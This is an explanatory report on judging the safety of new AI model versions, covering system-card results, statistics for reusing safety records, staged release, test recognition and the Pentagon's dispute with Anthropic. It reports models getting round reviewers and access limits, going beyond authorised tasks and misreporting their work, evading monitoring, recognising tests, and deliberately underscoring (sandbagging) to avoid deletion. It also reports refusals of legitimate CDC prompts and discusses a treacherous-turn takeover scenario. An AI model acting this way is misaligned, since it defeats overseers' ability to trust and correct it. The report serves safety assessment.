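OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), compares the model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and concludes that Astra is better aligned, meaning it more reliably acts as its developer and users intend. The next table gives some of the results. OpenAI designed most of these tests to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates do not describe ordinary use.

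| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Trying to get round a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a decoy system during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Following improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causing an unintended outcome in office software, under the usual rules for asking permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |

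OpenAI also simulated how Astra would handle more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. On matched tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But it was harder to monitor than Sol, because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal misbehaviour there.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September announced that it had shelved the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than the previous version in OpenAI's internal tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users about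 its work.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports one improvement in the model, which was less inclined to give up when a task became hard. The two changes may be connected, since a model that rarely gives up has more chances to push past a restriction. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

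GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. The newsletter thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026). The new version did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also evaded monitoring better in some tests and showed more signs of evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test.

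OpenAI had also found that the model was less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). In response, it changed which high-risk requests the model refuses. It also expanded monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened containment of its internal training and tests. All these comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show which of GPT-6.1's faults OpenAI fixed, or how.

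OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Customers will probably give a cheaper, more capable model more tasks, and harder ones, so the number of incidents could rise even if the new version misbehaved no more often per task.

A developer's own rating can change just as quickly. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and as "low", one step worse, for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. A risk rating depends on what a model can do as well as how it tends to behave, so the change does not necessarily mean that Opus 5.5 behaves worse. But a buyer who had approved Opus 5 because of its rating could not assume that Opus 5.5 had the same rating.

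### What a clean year shows about the next version

GPT-6 Astra had been out for only 75 days when OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 card, so OpenAI couldn't yet claim that earlier versions had run safely for a year, let alone conclude that the new one is safe because it matches their benchmark scores. Vendors will make this kind of argument more often as model lines get older.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. Here the claim is that the new version of Astra is safe, and the evidence is the earlier version's clean year and the two versions' matching scores. The argument connecting them is that two versions with the same scores will cause harm equally often.

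The case depends mostly on that argument, which is also its weakest part. Lee and colleagues point out that showing a system is "no worse than baseline" weakens the deductive basis of a safety case, which then has to rely on induction and statistics. The baseline is often a person or system that nobody formally certified. If the old version had an unnoticed fault, a new version that is no worse may have it too.

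The year's clean record also belongs to a model that customers will no longer be running. Aircraft software stays fixed after certification, but developers keep retraining AI systems and giving them new data and tools. According to Lee and colleagues, such changes invalidate evidence collected once from an earlier configuration.

Matching benchmark scores can't fill this gap, because a benchmark covers far fewer cases than a year of use. Suppose the old version wrote 300,000 letters without an incident. By the rule of three, its incident rate is below about one in 100,000. If both versions then write the same 1,000 test letters without an error, the test shows only that the new version's rate is below about three in 1,000. The new version's incident rate could therefore still be up to about 300 times the upper limit for the old version.

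thezvi makes a stronger criticism, arguing that tests become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores "indicate we are losing ground". That is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits a model that shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did.

Lee and colleagues recommend updating the claims and evidence whenever the system changes. The old record is still useful because two versions may share much of their training and most of their safeguards. But it is hard to decide how much an assessor can infer from it about the new version.

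### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors often reuse an old record in full or discard it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes an approach between these two and applies it to a self-driving car. The car has driven through autumn and winter in one city without a failure and will now drive there in spring and summer. Its software stays the same, but rain, darkness and traffic change. The assessor wants to claim that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 driving scenarios in the new season.

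Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which is the probability the assessor gives each possible failure rate before seeing the data. The assessor then gives more weight to the rates that make the data more likely. Ordinary Bayesian methods need a complete prior, which is hard to justify for a new system. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only the parts of the prior they can defend and assumes the worst about the rest. It works as follows with the new season's data alone.

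The assessor begins with a partial belief, which in the paper's example is 80% confidence that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios. The assessor doesn't say how much lower the failure rate might be, or what it would be if this belief were wrong.

Many priors fit this belief, and the method uses the one that supports the claim least. It places the whole 80% at exactly one failure in 10,000, because any lower rate would make a clean record more likely and so help the claim more. It places the other 20% just above one in 1,000, where a car only just fails to meet the claim, so a clean record does as little as possible to rule that rate out.

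The last step is the update. Suppose the car gets through 200 scenarios without a failure. The probability of this is 98.0% at the lower rate and 81.9% at the higher one, so the confidence in the claim becomes

(0.8 × 0.980) / (0.8 × 0.980 + 0.2 × 0.819) = 0.827

Every other prior that fits the 80% belief gives at least this much confidence. If the remaining 20% were placed on a rate of one failure in 100, for example, the same 200 scenarios would raise confidence to 0.967. The assessor therefore doesn't have to guess how bad an unsafe car would be. However, the method ignores anything else the assessor knows, which is why Winkler and colleagues preferred candid estimates to conservative ones in their radiology example.

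### Why the old record stops helping

To use the winter record, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues add two beliefs. The assessor is also 80% confident that the failure rate is low in winter, and is 90% confident that the new season is no worse than the old one. The 90% reflects the drop in difficult scenarios from 14% of driving in the old season to 9% in the new one.

In the paper's example, 200 clean scenarios in the new season and none in the old give a confidence of 0.844. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old season raises this only to about 0.899, and further winter driving adds very little. The 1,000 scenarios from the old season count for about as much as 120 in the new one.

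Before any driving, the assessor allows a 20% chance that the car is not safe enough in the new season. In the least favourable case, half of this is the chance that the car is unsafe in both seasons, which a long clean winter makes unlikely. The other half, the remaining 10% of doubt, is the chance that the car is safe in winter but unsafe in summer. Such a car would be expected to have a clean winter, so no amount of winter driving counts against this possibility.

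The highest confidence that the old record can support comes from removing the first half of the doubt and keeping the second:

(0.8 × 0.980) / (0.8 × 0.980 + 0.1 × 0.819) = 0.905

The same calculation shows how much the result depends on the assumption that the new setting is no worse. In the next table, the 200 clean scenarios in the new season stay fixed and only the confidence in that assumption changes.

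| Confidence that the new setting is no worse | Upper limit on confidence in the claim, however long the old record |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.827 |
| 90% | 0.905 |
| 95% | 0.950 |
| 99% | 0.990 |

At 80%, the limit is the same as with no old record, because the doubt about the change could account for the whole 20% chance that the car is unsafe in the new season. At 99%, a long old record can be very valuable. To benefit from a long record, a vendor therefore has to show that the change did no harm, which a longer record cannot do.

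The paper's exact figures warrant some caution. Its 0.844 is higher than the 0.827 calculated above from the same 80% belief and 200 scenarios. For 1,000 winter scenarios, the paper gives 0.899, but its stated assumptions are also consistent with a prior that gives only 0.847. The paper omits its proof, so readers can't trace the source of these differences. The upper limits in the table don't depend on that proof, because they follow directly from the stated assumptions.

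### When a retrained model is "no worse"

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues chose a change that is easy to reason about, because an assessor can count the rainy days and dark hours in each season and knows that fewer of them should help. They leave changes to the system itself, such as software updates, for future work. Their numbers therefore do not apply directly to a new Astra model, but the same limit on borrowed evidence does, so a predecessor's safe record gives the hospital group no evidence about faults that only retraining introduced.

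For some updates, the claim that the new version is no worse is easy to defend. If the vendor keeps the same model but removes the agent's permission to send letters without approval, the agent can do less than before, so the risk should fall. Retraining is different because it can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. For example, OpenAI did not set out to make GPT-6.1 Astra more deceptive.

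The assumption can still be reasonable for a retrained model if it covers one kind of harm and rests on a direct comparison of the two versions. Both should have done the same tasks, with the same permissions and safeguards, and the tasks should resemble the buyer's own. OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work comes close to meeting these conditions for its own engineers. It would be much weaker evidence for a hospital, and OpenAI describes the results as more useful for judging internal risk than as a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

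The developer's name, a higher version number and a good average score are all poor grounds for assuming that a new model is safe. OpenAI reported that one of GPT-6 Astra's main improvements was staying within its authorised scope, but GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI released only weeks later, was worse at this. Tests can also give conflicting results about which version is worse, as those of OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute did for GPT-6 Astra and Sol.

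Starting from Sol, one new version improved on most tests, one was bad enough that OpenAI withheld it, and one was about the same on most tests but worse on several. Three versions are too few to estimate how often new versions get worse, but an assessor with no other evidence could hardly claim 80% confidence that the next one will be no worse. In the example above, the old record adds no information at that level of confidence.

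OpenAI could reply that customers never received GPT-6.1 Astra. It found the problem in release testing, so the versions that reach customers should be better than the average version it trains. This is a good reason to give the release process some credit. However, the process can only catch what the tests measure, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it knew that some behaviour had got worse. One of those changes, leaving out known obstacles, would matter to the hospital group, because the model might finish a letter without mentioning that it could not open the patient's latest blood test.

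### Staged release

A buyer who can't assume a new version is safe can still limit the harm it could do while its own track record grows. In a staged release, the new version starts with a small amount of work, and each period without incidents justifies only a somewhat larger amount in the next.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Inside the company, it had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before more employees could use it as a coding agent. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* quotes the company's plan to release it first to "a limited set of organizations" and then to all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". OpenAI planned to give a group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work first, and to widen that access later for defensive use.

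The rule of three can determine the size of each stage. After n clean tasks, the upper limit on the incident rate is about 3/n. If the next stage contains k times as many tasks as the clean record so far, the expected number of incidents in that stage is at most

kn × 3/n = 3k

The length of the record cancels out, so the limit depends only on how fast use grows. The next table shows this for a hospital group that starts with 1,000 clean letters and wants to reach a total of 10 million.

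| Size of each new stage | Most incidents to expect in the next stage | Stages needed |
|---|---|---|
| Half the record so far | 1.5 | 23 |
| Equal to the record so far | 3 | 14 |
| Nine times the record so far | 27 | 4 |
| Everything at once | About 30,000 | 1 |

If one incident occurs, the group can stop, find the cause and decide whether to continue. Even if the group judges it minor, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, so the next stage should be more than a third smaller to keep the same limit. If an error could kill a patient, even three expected incidents would be too many, and staff should keep checking every letter at every stage.

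A release stage is only useful if it lasts long enough for people to notice errors. A patient may take weeks to discover a wrong dose, so a few days without reported errors would mostly show that nobody had noticed one yet. OpenAI expanded access from selected organisations to all paying users within days, which could reveal crashes and obvious misbehaviour but hardly any harm that takes longer to appear. Early use also has to resemble later use. A hospital that starts with appointment reminders learns little about how the model would write letters explaining a cancer diagnosis.

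Some faults appear only at large scale. OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face, and a rollout stage with a single agent could not have revealed that behaviour. A buyer who plans to run many agents at once should therefore gradually increase both the number of agents and the number of tasks.

Frequent new versions make this harder. If each of the 14 stages in the doubling plan took one week, the hospital group would need 14 weeks to reach full use, but GPT-6.2 Astra arrived less than 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. A group that always switched to the newest version would have to start again before it had finished. The group may also be unable to choose when to switch, because Lee and colleagues note that a model's provider can update it without the system owner's control or notice.

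The hospital group should therefore ask for a contract that lets it stay on a fixed version and gives it notice of changes. It could then keep using the old version for most letters while it builds a track record for the new one on a small share of them. If the new version failed, the group could return to the old one, which it has already tested. If the vendor can show with a direct comparison that the new version is no worse at this kind of work, the group could reasonably start with a larger share.

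## Models that can tell when they are being tested

A clean record is good evidence of safety only if the system would have behaved the same way unobserved. In December 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers to what the tester appears to want. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three ways of looking for misbehaviour: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that actively search for faults. The models' ability to detect tests, called evaluation awareness, is a particular problem for the fixed tests.

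According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), each generation of models has been better at recognizing tests, because stronger models notice artificial details more easily. A new generation may therefore recognize a test that seemed realistic to the previous one.

### Six models in a test and in real use

OpenAI's post draws on a study by two of the company's researchers, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026). The study compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real situations. In the test, an agent comes across a warning during a task and should heed it. The real situations came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

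In 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test. But all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is surprising because the usual worry is that models behave better in tests.

The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain this. According to Infobae, they succeeded in 46.1% of test runs overall, but in 61.3% when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings and 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. In the latter runs, they may have ignored genuine warnings because they mistook them for an attacker's tricks.

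Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment to check the cause. Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference to their success rates, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the rates substantially in opposite directions. Test runs matched real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample. Still, test scores can clearly be wrong in either direction, since a test with an obvious purpose could make a model look safer than it is and a confusing test could make it look less safe.

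### How test recognition grew

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, measured evaluation awareness during one experimental training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. OpenAI reports that the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. In tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

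The two organisations also trained models not to act covertly against their instructions. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions fell from around 13% to 0.4%. But the researchers showed that recognising a test caused models to scheme less, so some of the improvement may have been limited to tests.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness in research by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory. These studies measure awareness differently, so their percentages are not comparable.

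### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the most serious version of this problem, which he called the treacherous turn, in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined an AI with harmful goals that cooperates while it is weak, because people could still shut it down or change it, and stops cooperating once it is strong enough to prevent that.

According to this argument, an AI with harmful goals would behave the same way as one with good goals while both are weak, so a track record of years of good behaviour could not show which one people were dealing with. That record might even make people more willing to give the AI power.

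Bostrom's scenario requires an AI that has lasting goals and can plan around them. A model without these traits can still have a misleadingly clean test record if it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, applies the argument to developers' current audits. It argues that if models often detect an audit and can hide their faults when they do, the audit should not be expected to catch those faults.

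### How much a clean test should change an assessor's mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the problem. It is simplest in terms of odds, here the probability that a model is safe divided by the probability that it is unsafe:

new odds = old odds × P(clean test if safe) / P(clean test if unsafe)

The last part, one probability divided by the other, is the likelihood ratio. If safe and unsafe models are both almost certain to produce a clean test, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

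Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe, which makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of safe. A safe model passes every test. If an unsafe model would misbehave in 1% of tests, each clean test multiplies the odds by 1/0.99, or about 1.01. If an unsafe model would recognise nearly every test and misbehave in only one in 100,000, each clean test multiplies the odds by about 1.00001.

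| Clean tests | Probability of unsafe, ratio 1.01 | Probability of unsafe, ratio 1.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 9.91% | 10.00% |
| 100 | 3.9% | 9.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.0005% | 9.91% |

At the higher ratio, 1,000 clean tests are nearly conclusive evidence that the model is safe, but at the lower ratio they provide only about as much evidence as a single clean test at the higher ratio.

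A small experiment suggests that recognising a test can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

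If runs were independent, a model that cheats 34% of the time would have ten clean runs in a row only 1.6% of the time, while one that cheats 7% of the time would do so 48% of the time. Without the extra line, ten clean runs would therefore be strong evidence against this kind of cheating, but with it they would be weak evidence. The work took only a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative.

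### Why repeating the test may not help

The table assumes that every test gives an unsafe model a separate chance to misbehave. But a model that recognises one artificial task will probably recognise others built in the same way, so it may pass all of them for the same reason.

Suppose half of all unsafe models recognise every test and always behave well in them. The other half recognise none and misbehave in 1% of them. A long clean record practically rules out the second half, but it can't count against the first. The probability that the model is unsafe therefore never falls below

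(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 5.3%

The probability that the model is unsafe is 5.3% after 1,000 clean tests and still 5.3% after a million. If nine in ten unsafe models recognised every test, the probability would not fall below 9.1%. The same kind of limit applies when an assessor uses an old version's record to judge a retrained model.

Varied tasks usually make a test more informative, but here they help only if the model fails to recognise some of them as tests. An assessor may learn less from a hundred difficult scenarios that all look artificial than from ten that the model takes for real work.

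### Tests that a model fails to recognise

One reply is that models don't always recognize tests, so test results still provide some evidence. According to The Decoder, Needham and colleagues found that most models overestimated how accurately they could tell tests from real use. In 16.3% of its test runs, even the most test-aware of OpenAI's six models did not mention a test.

Tests could provide strong evidence about a model even if it recognises most of them. If an unsafe model failed to recognise 16.3% of tests and misbehaved in 5% of those, it would misbehave in about 0.8% of all tests. If the tests were independent, 1,000 without misbehaviour would reduce the probability that a model was unsafe from 10% to about 0.003%.

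A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, which weakens this reply. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent could falsify records to avoid a penalty. Between a late stage of the experimental training run and the released version of o3, misbehaviour in this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and written reasoning about oversight or grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

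Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has a similar doubt about its own models, which it thinks may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers currently believe. The tests that models don't recognise may also be ones in which even an unsafe model has little reason to misbehave. Because recognition is imperfect, a clean record is still some evidence of safety, but nobody can yet reliably measure how much.

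### Ordinary use

The objection applies less to evidence from ordinary use, where the six OpenAI models suspected a test far less often. Developers can imitate ordinary use before release by replaying real conversations with a new model, as OpenAI does to predict how often a model will misbehave. Outside evaluators generally lack access to private conversations, so OpenAI has examined whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations.

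Replays are only as realistic as their simulated parts. Infobae reports that OpenAI warned a model may still notice a simulation if its tools give inconsistent answers. Studying a model in real use avoids this problem, but it exposes people to harm if the model turns out to be unsafe.

A model may also behave well in real use only because it believes someone is monitoring it. OpenAI points out that such a model may misbehave where it believes nobody is. For the hospital group, a clean record on letters that staff checked may therefore not carry over to letters they don't check. When the group stops checking every letter, it should keep checking a random sample.

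Ordinary use also seldom includes the situations that worry Bostrom. An agent that writes appointment letters for a year gets no opportunity to seize control of anything, so its clean record is almost no evidence of what it would do if it got the chance. This is a serious gap for a regulator concerned with catastrophic risk, but it matters much less to the hospital group, which only wants to know whether the agent writes letters safely.

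### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal computations, which may show that it recognizes a test even when it doesn't say so. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes how Anthropic researchers did this with an earlier model. They found and suppressed internal patterns associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

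Testing a model with these patterns suppressed comes closer than counting clean tests to measuring how it behaves when it does not think it is being tested, which is what an assessor wants to know. The result was fairly reassuring, because Sonnet 4.5 still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognition explained only part of its improvement. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports an effect in the same direction, with more covert harmful behaviour when researchers removed awareness and less when they added it.

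But researchers can suppress only the patterns they have found. They also need to connect those patterns to behaviour, and developers do not always publish that analysis. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic looked for internal signs that the model was treating an audit as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models.

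As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested had changed the model's behaviour. The audit overstated the model's safety if this awareness made the model more careful in those transcripts, and understated it if the awareness made the model careless. From the 43% alone, an assessor can conclude only that they should be less confident in the result.

### Recognising a test without meaning to deceive

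Anthropic thinks Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests without planning to deceive the testers. According to Transformer, the company suspects that recognising a test may simply make the model think more about its ethical principles. OpenAI's experiment also supports distinguishing between recognising a test and deceiving the testers, because telling models only that they were being tested did not significantly change how they behaved.

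Some results are harder to explain this way. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test in which o3 found a note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers but deliberately submitted a failing score, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. This shows that a model can lower its score because of what it expects to follow, but one such result does not show that o3 has lasting goals of the kind Bostrom described.

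Motive matters less for interpreting a model's test score than for predicting when the model will fail. If thinking about ethics makes a model behave better in tests than in use, its clean record overstates its safety even though it never meant to deceive anyone. A model that is merely less careful in ordinary use will make mistakes that monitoring can catch early, while one that hides its intentions may behave well until a failure would do the most damage.

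### Why bad behaviour is better evidence

An unsafe model may have a reason to behave well in a test, but a safe model rarely has a reason to behave badly. A failure can therefore be very informative even when a pass isn't. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 tests and a safe model in 1 of every 100,000. If the probability that a model is unsafe starts at 10%, a clean test lowers it to 9.99%, while a failure raises it to 92%.

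The same applies to tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. A high score shows that the model has the ability, but a low score may only mean that the model did not use it, as with o3's chemistry test.

This asymmetry is limited because a safe model may fail a test it has misunderstood. If safe models misbehaved in one test in 2,000 for this reason, the probability that the model in the example was unsafe would rise to only 18% after its failure. The six OpenAI models show that such misunderstandings can be common.

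A model may also behave worse because it thinks someone is grading it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that encouraged cheating. On alignment tasks unrelated to hacking or grading, this model behaved no worse than the ordinary version. But when researchers told it it would be graded and made the grader visible, it did things it otherwise refused to do.

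A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, and it can hurt real people if it then behaves recklessly. Claude Mythos 5 made this mistake during the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI's models suspected a test in up to 23.5% of real situations.

The organisations the model broke into suffered the same harm whatever it believed, so an assessor should count these breaches as incidents. But the model's belief affects what the assessor can infer about its likely behaviour elsewhere. The runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real are therefore stronger evidence against the model.

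## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" to national security. The label is binary and, unlike a test score or a safety grade that a buyer can ignore, it has legal force. It bars a company's products from certain government work. The designation followed a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's model Claude, not a security breach.

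The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. A federal judge in California struck down the designation under one law in August, and an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other in September.

### From a contract dispute to a legal label

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon still granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

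That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another vendor.

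On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the designation and told every company that does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

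The formal designations followed on 3 March. One used 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law about the military's national security systems. The other used 41 U.S.C. § 4713, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). That section is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

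| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Risk defined by the law | That "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | That someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the court require malice? | Yes | No |
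| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked | 8 April: left in force |
| Judgment | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: upheld, 2–1 |

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the laws. Lin held that § 3252 concerns covert acts such as sabotage, not open insistence on contract terms. The D.C. Circuit's majority held that § 4713 also covers manipulation without malice. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report on myMotherLode, quotes the majority as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the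 California court's conclusions.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading § 4713 more narrowly. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she did not think it covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May she had called the Pentagon's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government".

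The courts also disagreed about the department's motive, and the wording of the laws cannot explain that disagreement. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" between the criticism and the designation, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority thought the department had acted because negotiations failed.

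Lin's account of the motive fits the documents better. In its four-page risk memo, the department cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Even if Anthropic had said nothing in public, the failed negotiations might have led the department to exclude Claude from some work, but they are a less convincing explanation for an order that military contractors stop all business with the company.

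### What had happened and what the department predicted

The government relied on a few past events and on predictions about what Anthropic might do. The next table separates them.

| Evidence | What had happened | What the government inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency | Claude might refuse tasks that the military needs |
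| A question about an operation | An Anthropic executive asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation | Anthropic might interfere with operations |
| Restrictions | Anthropic refused to allow two uses and trained Claude to decline some requests | Anthropic might build its own limits into the military's models |
| Control over new versions | Anthropic trains every new version of Claude | Anthropic might secretly alter a future version |

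The refusals come closest to a track record of unreliability, but they occurred at the CDC, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic worked with the CDC to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. The record doesn't show how many prompts Claude refused or answered, so nobody can calculate a refusal rate from it.

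The question about the operation is even weaker evidence. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or something else. Anthropic did nothing to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to it.

The rest of the record favoured Anthropic. The company said that, apart from the argument over restrictions, it had received only positive feedback from government customers. The department had identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March. It later audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended changes, and the government did not claim to have found any.

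For most of those two years, though, the department accepted Anthropic's restrictions. The company had no reason to work against its customer, so its good conduct is little evidence of what it would do after losing a serious dispute.

The strength of the government's case therefore depends on what the government needs to predict. It was almost certain that Anthropic would not support autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, because the company had said so. But there was almost no support for the prediction that it would secretly sabotage a model. Lin found no "articulable basis" for that prediction, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly and offered to leave, which is quite different from how a saboteur behaves.

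The D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by contract. The prediction the court relied on has some support, because Anthropic acknowledged that it trains restrictions into Claude. But the two disputed prohibitions were only terms in a contract. According to Lin, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

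One of the original predictions in the department's memo, that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, turned out to be technically wrong. Anthropic submitted evidence that a deployed model does not change on its own and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. The government offered no evidence against this and dropped the claim, arguing instead that a future version might contain hidden changes.

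### A risk to this particular buyer

According to a commentary in National Law Review, the D.C. Circuit reads § 4713 to mean that a supplier is a risk if it might deny, disrupt or limit functions that the government considers necessary. The label therefore measures whether a supplier is reliable for the Pentagon's purposes, not whether a model would harm the public.

Anthropic could therefore have the highest grade in the AI Safety Index and be a supply chain risk without contradiction. The same behaviour could even support both judgements. A reviewer might credit the company for refusing to let its model control autonomous weapons, while a general who needs such weapons would see the refusal as a fault. The majority made a similar distinction when it said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

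The hospital group can learn almost nothing about patient letters from the label. The CDC episode behind it is more useful, because a health agency found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The group should test whether its vendor's agent refuses legitimate medical requests, which it could do without knowing about the label.

### The government's case

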